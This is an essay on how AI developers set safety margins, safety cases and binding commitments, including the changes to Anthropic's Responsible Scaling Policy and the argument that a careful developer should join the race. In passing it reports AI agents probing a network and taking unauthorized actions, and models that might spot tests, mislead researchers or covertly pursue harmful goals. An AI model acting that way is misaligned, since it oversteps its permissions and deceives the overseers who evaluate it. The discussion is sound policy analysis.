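Builders used safety factors long before they had good theories of failure. Galambos, a structural engineer, writes that these factors evolved from past successes and failures as well as from research. AI developers could begin to set safety margins the same way. A developer cannot check an estimated 2% chance of harm against a single release, but it can predict what share of harmful requests its filters will miss and then measure the actual share. If it has made 20 such predictions and the worst was wrong by a factor of three, the chance that the next will be wrong by more is 1 in 21, provided that the next case resembles the others. With only five predictions, the chance is 1 in 6. A model trained at a new scale may not resemble the earlier cases at all, so the developer would need a larger margin for it.

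People can also learn from one bad event by imagining a worse version of it. After the North Sea flood of 1953, a Dutch commission worked out how high the water would have risen if every contributing factor had been at its maximum on the same night. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, it would have reached 5 metres above standard sea level instead of 3.85. Based on flood records, a level of 5 metres had a yearly chance of one in 10,000, and the commission recommended that figure as its safety standard because its cost-benefit analysis was so uncertain. OpenAI could ask how much harm its agents would have done in July 2026 with more skill, more time and a more important target than Hugging Face. However, it would have to guess at some of the factors that increase harm, whereas the commission knew which factors raise the sea.

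Another remedy is to have several barriers, so that safety does not depend on choosing one limit well. Hansson describes the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and buries them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason nobody thought of, the clay and the rock may still contain the waste. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed that its watertight compartments would keep it from sinking. An AI developer could combine barriers by removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its answers and giving access only to vetted customers.

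Barriers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks, and each fails for its own reasons, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If a single trick defeats all three in 5% of attacks, more than 5% get through, and further barriers with the same weakness will not stop that trick. Shared weaknesses matter more against attackers than against natural hazards, such as groundwater reaching a canister, because attackers look for them. A developer therefore gains more from barriers of different kinds, such as a filter and a limit on who may use the model, than from three similar filters.

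A developer can also explain in writing why it believes its margins and barriers are sufficient, and let outsiders look for mistakes. Engineers call this document a safety case, and the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the practice. Aviation engineers build the case from design decisions they make throughout development, and they do not consider an aircraft safe merely because it passed a test flight without crashing. Most work on safety cases for AI starts after the model is finished and uses the fact that testers found nothing wrong as its argument, so the developer is again relying on tests that may understate the danger.

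Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Outside reviewers can prevent this only if they see the evidence and can affect the outcome. Collman and colleagues would let companies present their estimates in private, provided that the auditors and regulators present can recognise inadequate work and have the power to stop it.

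## Rules and advance commitments

A safety margin protects nobody if the developer abandons it as soon as a model comes close to the limit. The people who set the margin may intend to respect it, but when the time comes they will have a finished model, impatient customers and new arguments for going ahead. A developer can instead decide in advance what it will do, and then do it without working out the consequences again. People who judge acts only by their consequences can have good reasons to do this.

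### Reasons not to calculate every time

Calculating the consequences of an action takes time. John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1861 that navigation depends on astronomy, but that sailors go to sea with an almanac in which the calculations are already done. Similarly, if an AI agent starts probing another company's network in the middle of the night, the engineer on duty needs an instruction she can follow at once, such as to shut the agent down.

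Rules can also protect a developer from its own bias. In the worked example, suppose p, the chance that the tests missed a danger, is 2% for half of a developer's models and 8% for the other half.

| How the developer decides | Value at p = 2% | Value at p = 8% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates with correct estimates of p | 78 | 51.2 | 64.6 |
| Always chooses restricted release | 57.8 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
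| Calculates with estimates three times too low | 78 | 12 | 45 |

The fixed rule does better than calculation only when the developer's estimates are badly biased. If the estimates were only 10% too low, the developer would make the right choice in both cases by calculating, and would do better than under the rule. So the case for the rule depends on how far the developer trusts its own judgement.

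Other people can also plan around a rule more easily than around a developer's future calculations. A hospital can safely build its records system on a model if the supplier has promised a year's notice before withdrawing it. That benefit disappears if the supplier drops the promise whenever a new calculation favours doing so.

### Rules of thumb and binding rules

Consequentialists disagree about how firmly to hold a rule. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1956 that moral rules are mere rules of thumb. In his view, people follow them to save time or because they distrust their own judgement, and should break them when confident that doing so will have better results. A developer that treated "selected customers first" as a rule of thumb would skip the restricted release whenever it was sure that a model was safe.

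R. M. Hare gave rules a larger role in *Moral Thinking* (1981). On his two-level view, people should live by fairly simple principles and calculate consequences mainly when they choose those principles or when two of them conflict. He imagined an archangel who could calculate every time because it had unlimited knowledge and no bias. Human beings have limited knowledge and are biased, so Hare wanted them to train themselves to follow good principles firmly enough to feel guilty about breaking them. A company could do the same by having its board choose rules well before a release and not letting managers reopen them during the launch. Hare still considered the rules only a decision procedure, so an act that broke a good principle could turn out to have been right.

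In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a form of rule-consequentialism, arguing that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. The effort of teaching a code counts against its value, which favours a code that is short and easy to learn. The best code would include a rule against breaking promises, so someone who broke a promise for a slightly better result would have acted wrongly even if she was right about the result.

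Hooker avoids the worst results of this view by including a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. A developer that had promised not to release a model before outside testing could therefore release it early to stop a deadly epidemic. Hooker accepts that people need judgement to decide what counts as a disaster. Like precautionary principles, the rule causes problems when either choice could plausibly lead to disaster. If most important decisions about AI are like this, the exception will apply to most of them, and the ordinary rules will settle very little.

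### A plan made in January and abandoned in June

Smart and Hare recommend rules partly because people calculate badly. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem that affects even a planner who calculates perfectly and never changes her goals. Suppose a government announces that it will not build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, which would be best. But they know that once the houses are there, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the defences. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will not want to carry it out when the time comes.

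A developer can face the same problem. In January, it plans to pause in June if its next model crosses a capability threshold, unless new safeguards are ready. Building the safeguards requires managers to lend engineers from other teams, which delays products, at a loss of 10. The managers will do this only if they believe the company will otherwise pause. The safeguards have a 90% chance of being ready by June with these engineers and no chance without them. Let p be 5%, and suppose the safeguards reduce the harm from a missed danger from 1,000 to 50. For simplicity, restricted release is not an option.

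In June, full release is worth 92.5 with the safeguards and 45 without them, and pausing is worth 0.

| What the managers expect | Calculation | Expected value in January |
|---|---|---|
| The company is certain to keep its promise | 0.9 × 92.5 + 0.1 × 0 − 10 | 73 |
| The company will release the model anyway | 45 | 45 |

In January the company would like to bind itself. If the safeguards then fail in June, as one in ten do, pausing is worth 0 and releasing the model is worth 45. The company will therefore prefer to release it, even though its goals and its knowledge of the danger have not changed. The managers can foresee this in January, so they will not lend the engineers unless something forces the company to keep its word. Without the engineers, the company will end up with 45 instead of 73.

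The company might fool its managers once and do slightly better than if it had kept its promise (78 against 73), but the managers would be harder to fool the next time.

With these numbers, a binding promise helps the company only if its engineers have at least a 59% chance of finishing the safeguards on time. If the chance were 10%, a company that kept its promise would have an expected value of about −1, compared with the 45 it could get without promising.

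In practice, the company might also have a good reason to change its mind in June. If new tests had lowered p to 1%, releasing the model without the safeguards would be worth 89. But its managers, wanting the revenue, might instead have persuaded themselves that p was 1%. In each case the company could say, truthfully or at least sincerely, that circumstances had changed, and outsiders would struggle to tell which case it was.

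### If-then commitments

Several AI developers have tried to bind themselves with if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that ability would need. If a model has the ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays training or release. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on such a commitment, because it places little burden on the developer until then.

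Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and promote these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that laws might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

METR also proposed an escape clause for when less cautious developers pressed ahead. A company could continue if it had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, so requiring it would give them a reason not to use the clause lightly.

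Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. The frameworks differ in what they require before the developer goes ahead.

| Policy | What the developer requires before going ahead |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | The safeguards listed for that level of ability, or else a pause |
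| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before releasing a model of "High" ability, and already during development for "Critical" ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Approval by a company body of a written case for safety before a release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Certain existing protections, a published assessment of the risk, and a judgement on whether the benefits justify it |

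The first three policies have an if-then form, while Anthropic's current policy leaves more to judgement at the time. In all four, the company itself decides whether it has met the requirement.

A red line is an absolute prohibition that applies whatever the safeguards or benefits, whereas an if-then commitment lets a developer go ahead once it has the right safeguards. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Possible prohibitions included a ban on letting AI systems control nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

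A consequentialist can support a red line if people would abuse any exception to it. Inspectors can also check whether a developer has broken a flat ban more easily than whether its safeguards are adequate. But a ban has to describe its target precisely. A ban on "uncontrolled" self-replication by AI systems, for instance, is partly an if-then rule, because someone has to decide how much control is enough.

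### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

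The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund report that a footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also changed the requirements several times, as its list of revisions shows (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests, it said. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, it stopped requiring that standard's security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Either change may have been sensible, but Anthropic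 made both when the old wording had become inconvenient.

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The work required help from many teams with other priorities, and the published goal gave them a reason to cooperate, much as managers in the January example lend engineers because they take the promise seriously. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

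On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the next threshold in the company's policy because it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic said that ruling out this ability was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

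### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group, arguing that one company could not make AI safe by stopping alone, and dropped its promise to pause.

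The new policy added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists target dates for what Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally. The report also contains the risk-benefit determination, which is Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks.

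Four revisions followed. In April Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means that computing power and research methods together improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. At this threshold, the company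 promises to pursue its Roadmap goals and submit its Risk Report to at least one outside expert. It recommends that the industry do much more, including securing itself against most state attackers, but does not promise to do this alone.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the rewriting and had argued for it for about a year. One of his main complaints is that the old policy distorted risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop, possibly for years, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

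Karnofsky also thought the targets were out of reach. The higher safety levels implied protecting the models' weights from the best-equipped states. RAND has written that the strictest security standard of this kind is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. With such a goal, staff could gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope that the threshold was far away. He compares the new Roadmap to a runner who trains for a personal best instead of a world record. In the January example, the promise stopped being useful when the safeguards' chance of being ready fell below 59%, and he thought the chance of meeting the higher standards in time was much lower than that.

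Another reason is that the evidence of danger may be unclear. Karnofsky had once expected a fairly clear moment when a company could show the world that its models were dangerous. Instead, for the nine months after May 2025, Anthropic could not show whether the biological risk was low or high. He argues that a company that paused under such uncertainty would look alarmist and would persuade few governments to act.

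More generally, he thinks a rigid promise makes the wrong choice harder later if the people making it foresee the future well, but gets in the way of the right choice if they don't. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doubts that anyone could describe them precisely enough in advance.

The complaint about distorted assessments is valid, but it does not by itself justify removing the required pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend outside checks on risk estimates. It would then have had to accept their verdict even though it thought the required safeguards were impossible, so this remedy works only if the safeguards are achievable. Removing the pause also leaves the company with an incentive to understate risk, because a Risk Report showing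 high risk would still alarm customers, investors and regulators.

### The dispute over the change

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop. Critics say some had relied on it when they chose where to work or defended the company in public. Karnofsky accepts that the impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it, though he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

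In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers the change a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty before the change.

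A deeper criticism is that a rule isn't binding if whoever wrote it can change it at will. If a company promises to pause but can cancel the promise when the time comes, it has only told people what it currently expects to do. Karnofsky can answer that even such a policy changes behaviour, because staff and executives are embarrassed to miss a published goal. The work on jailbreaks supports him. But companies will weigh that embarrassment against the money at stake, which grows as models become more valuable.

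Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would end its ability to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would encourage it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a dangerously risky model, and that publishing a report of unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a pause.

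They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that it had the power to keep, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Even if some targets were unreachable, that is no reason to avoid binding promises about the others.

### How a Risk Report argues

Most of the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns the chance that a model working inside the company would secretly pursue harmful goals. It covers mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and rests on these claims:

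- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The faults that researchers know about have a low expected harm.
- A severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- Hidden faults that appear only in certain situations have a low expected harm.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company's safeguards would be likely to stop it in most of the cases considered, though only somewhat likely if the hidden fault affected all its behaviour.
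- The list of dangers is sufficient, and the risk that someone deliberately built a harmful model is low.

For the third claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately corrupted training, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but a model that recognised when researchers were testing it might have misled them in more than one of these ways. The report lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than Anthropic believes. It also warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

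This argument depends heavily on the claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. If it is low enough, a model's ordinary benefits will outweigh it without a close calculation. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had no plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly. If its policy had required action at a fixed level of risk, readers could have asked whether that level had been reached. Instead they have to ask whether the company's overall judgement was reasonable, which is much harder to settle.

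Outside reviewers can help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust them without seeing much of the evidence.

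### The threshold and the delay of late 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, about nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for faster AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain about this. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, declaring a model to be at a similar level would have required a pause or slowdown.

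In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued on 30 November that developers had to slow down enough to get through a treacherous period safely. He had also called for slower progress in September, and he still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to other work, including alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

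Karnofsky's supporters can say that Anthropic slowed down when it saw a reason to, without a binding promise and at considerable commercial cost. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, so the company had acted before it was forced to. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic would race ahead once it had removed the promise.

The six-week delay is weaker evidence about what the company would do if the safety work took two years. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with the progress by January. The company itself will decide whether it is satisfied. The old promise was meant for a situation where the company was not satisfied but badly wanted to continue, and a six-week delay does not test that promise.

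Anthropic also adopted a new rule requiring a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had kept this rule, whereas a promise to wait until safeguards are "adequate" would be harder to check. Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step, and a danger that took a month to appear would emerge only after the period had ended.

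### Rule worship

Smart used the term "rule worship" for following a rule when breaking it would clearly be better, and he thought it irrational for anyone who cares about consequences. By this reasoning, a developer should not hold back a model it knows would save lives just because of a rule it wrote two years earlier.

Hare answers that the developer usually believes, rather than knows, that breaking the rule would be better. Companies that stand to gain from a release tend to believe this too often. This is a good answer when the developer's judgement is poor, but it gives no reason to keep a rule when that judgement is plainly correct.

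Another answer, from the January example, is that the promise is valuable because the managers expect the company to keep it even in June, when it would rather not. A company known to break its promises whenever that looked better would never have got the engineers. The drawback is that, one time in ten, the company has to choose an option worth 0 over one worth 45. Derek Parfit argued that it can be right to give oneself a disposition that will sometimes lead to acts with worse consequences, and called such acts "blameless wrongdoing". Someone who thinks wrongdoing cannot be blameless will probably side with Smart.

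Hooker rejects the objection's assumption that rule-consequentialism rests on a duty to aim at producing as much good as possible. He defends the theory because he thinks it fits people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. An agent who never aimed to produce the most good does not contradict herself by keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good.

### Rules written for the wrong threats

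A developer writes its rules before it knows what will go wrong. Anthropic's policies focused on weapons and the automation of research, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed its references to cyber operations. In the following months, cybersecurity incidents led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk. Anthropic then made changes that a threshold for biological weapons would not have required. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

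A badly aimed rule can also take effort away from more useful work. Karnofsky says that the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

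The developer can write more general rules. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause certain harms, without fixing the tests in advance. This covers dangers nobody has listed, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. The developer can also combine detailed and general rules. A detailed rule would apply unless the developer could show an independent reviewer that it no longer served its purpose, and a general rule would cover whatever the detailed one missed.

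Fixed dates for revising the rules would also help. A company that reviews its thresholds every six months can correct mistakes, and it will attract less suspicion than one that finds a mistake the week before a launch.

### When exceptions swallow the rule

In 1965 the philosopher David Lyons argued that some forms of rule-utilitarianism collapse into the case-by-case weighing they were supposed to replace. Suppose a developer has the rule "never release a model before outside testing", but in some emergency an early release would do more good. A rule with an exception for that emergency would then have better results. The same reasoning supports an exception for every other case where breaking the rule would do more good. The rule eventually becomes "never release a model before outside testing unless that would do more good", and the developer has to weigh the consequences of each release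 anyway.

Hooker replies that such a code would be very hard to teach, and that people would not trust one another if anyone could always claim an exception. The difficulty of teaching is a strong objection to a moral code that billions of children must learn. It is a weaker objection to a company's code, because the company's lawyers can manage a long list of exceptions, but the objection about trust still applies.

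Anthropic's escape clause changed much as Lyons described. It began as an exception for an extreme emergency, then came to cover a more ordinary situation, and version 3.0 removed the promise that the clause had qualified. The company now decides by weighing the benefits of its models against their risks, though it publishes its reasons.

An exception can avoid this effect if its wording leaves little to the developer's judgement. Outsiders can check an exception such as "unless the World Health Organization has declared an emergency and asked for the model", whereas "unless the benefits outweigh the risks" depends on the developer's own assessment. Someone other than the developer could also decide when an exception applies, as a court does when a company asks to be released from a contract.

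### What would make a rule binding

People often compare safety frameworks to the story of Ulysses in the *Odyssey*, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The plan works only because other people control the ropes, whereas a developer that enforces its own promises can release itself from them.

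Governments have dealt with time inconsistency by giving control of interest rates to central banks, so that ministers cannot cut them before an election. A developer could similarly let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's trust can request a review of a Risk Report, which is a much smaller power. Amodei has proposed laws that would place evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. These evaluators could discover that a company had broken a promise, but someone would still need the power to enforce the promise.

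A rule can also be binding even if it is possible to break. The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government may do best with a central bank that it can overrule only by accepting a penalty. If the penalty is the right size, the government accepts it in a real emergency and otherwise leaves the bank alone.

Suppose the developer in the June example faces a penalty of 60 for releasing a model without the promised safeguards. At p = 5%, releasing it is worth 45, which is less than the penalty, so the developer keeps its promise. If new tests lower p to 1%, releasing it is worth 89, so the developer accepts the penalty and releases the model. Any penalty between 45 and 89 would deter the developer from giving in to temptation in the first case while still letting it act on a good reason in the second.

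This works much less well if the developer bears only a tenth of the losses. Releasing the model is then worth 90 to the developer at p = 5% and 98 at p = 1%, so the price would have to fall between 90 and 98, and nobody could set it that accurately. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the price would have to be twice as high. Making developers liable for the harm they cause would therefore make other penalties easier to set. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Amodei and Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that liability should stay but is not enough alone. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, no court could collect the full damages from it.

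Existing laws impose modest penalties for breaking a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days, with fines of up to $1 million for a breach. That is little for a company of Anthropic's size, and the law does not stop a developer from weakening its framework and then following the weaker version. Anthropic's legally required framework is also a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can rewrite the policy without changing the framework.

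To bind itself further, a developer could promise to publish any weakening of its rules six months before it takes effect. Staff, customers and lawmakers would then have time to object or leave, and the company could not remove a rule in the week it first applied. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the day the company announced it. A developer could also shorten the notice period, unless it had written the period into its corporate charter or customer contracts, which it could not change without someone else's consent.

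## The argument that someone less careful will build it

A developer can bind itself with rules, but it cannot stop less careful competitors from building the same technology. People who warn that AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway often give this as their reason for continuing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Other companies or countries will build the technology whether or not this developer does.
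2. The outcome will be better with a careful developer at the frontier than with only less careful ones.
3. A developer should choose whichever option leads to the better outcome.
4. So a careful developer should take part instead of abstaining.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the sequel, he says that Anthropic's founders expected the total risk from AI to be lower with the company than without it. They thought other companies would copy its safety methods, partly to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

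### The forecasts in the argument

The argument depends on two forecasts, that others will build the technology anyway and that a careful developer improves the outcome. Both are as uncertain as other forecasts about AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a world in which one company pauses, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that no particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

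Even if someone else will eventually build the technology, the timing matters. If the next developer would need three more years, the careful developer, by abstaining, could give everyone those three years to prepare.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a forecast of this kind. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His decision to speak up may still have been reasonable given what he knew in 1939.

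The claim that a careful developer improves the outcome depends on several quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system from a careless company would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe and one from a careful company 10%. If the careful company joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system first, it lowers the total risk by about 3.3 percentage points. But its money and talent speed up the race. If each month of acceleration adds 0.4 points of risk, the company does more harm than good once it brings the system forward by about eight months. If each month adds only 0.05 points, the company could bring the system forward by five years and still reduce the risk.

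The argument also holds only if the company stays careful under competition. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of both companies feared executives would choose profits over safety. If commercial pressure raised the careful company's risk from 10% to 18%, its gain from taking part would shrink from 3.3 percentage points to 0.7, and less than two months of acceleration at the higher rate would cancel what remained.

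The argument also sets no level of risk at which a company should stop. By this reasoning, a company that thought its own system had a 90% chance of killing everyone should still build it if a rival's system would have a 95% chance. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That limit is sensible, but he needs another principle to justify it, because the rival would still be there.

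### George the chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. He is in poor health, and his wife has to work to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

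A utilitarian seems bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected even more to the idea that it was obvious.

Williams's objection concerns integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing these weapons is one of George's. A utilitarian treats this commitment as one preference among many, which George must give up whenever other people's plans mean that keeping it would lead to a worse outcome. What George should do with his life then depends on how zealous the other chemist is. Williams traced this to the utilitarian view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He thought a person who accepted this view would become alienated from his own actions.

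Consequentialists can reply that the weapons' victims have more at stake than George does, and that his concern for his own integrity looks self-indulgent if his refusal means that more people die. They can also accept much of what Williams says by distinguishing what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist may keep deep commitments without constantly calculating their effects, if a life with such commitments does more good overall. A world in which most chemists could not bring themselves to make weapons might well be safer, even if one of them occasionally refused a job he should have taken.

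The reply about the victims is strong in George's case partly because Williams tells the reader what will happen if George refuses. A real chemist would have only the word of a recruiter who wants to fill the post.

Williams's point applies more directly to an engineer considering a job at an AI company than to the company itself. An engineer who has long opposed building superintelligence has the kind of commitment he described. A company's founders and staff can build their lives around their convictions, but the company can't. Someone who thinks the company should abstain will usually need a different argument, such as that its forecasts are wrong or that it has no right to impose the risk.

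### How a company differs from George

George would fill a post that already exists, so the laboratory would have the same number of chemists either way. A new AI company is more like a second weapons laboratory that has better safety rules, hires many of the best chemists and raises billions of dollars. The first laboratory would probably work faster in response. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field.

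Unlike a junior chemist, a leading company can also influence governments. It can demonstrate that a safeguard works, publish evidence of danger and ask for laws that bind its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. But a company can do these things without leading. Amodei says in a footnote that a company that is behind can still influence others by its example, though less. His argument therefore supports taking part more strongly than being first.

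Finally, the company has far more to gain than George would from his salary. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The argument may still be right, but a company that stands to earn billions by accepting it should ask outsiders to check its forecasts.

### Marginal risk in developers' policies

If the chance of a catastrophe is 20% without a company's model on the market and 21% with it, the absolute risk is 21% and the marginal risk, the amount the model adds, is one percentage point. The distinction is often useful. For example, if a dozen free models already explain how to pick a lock, a developer protects nobody by making its own model refuse.

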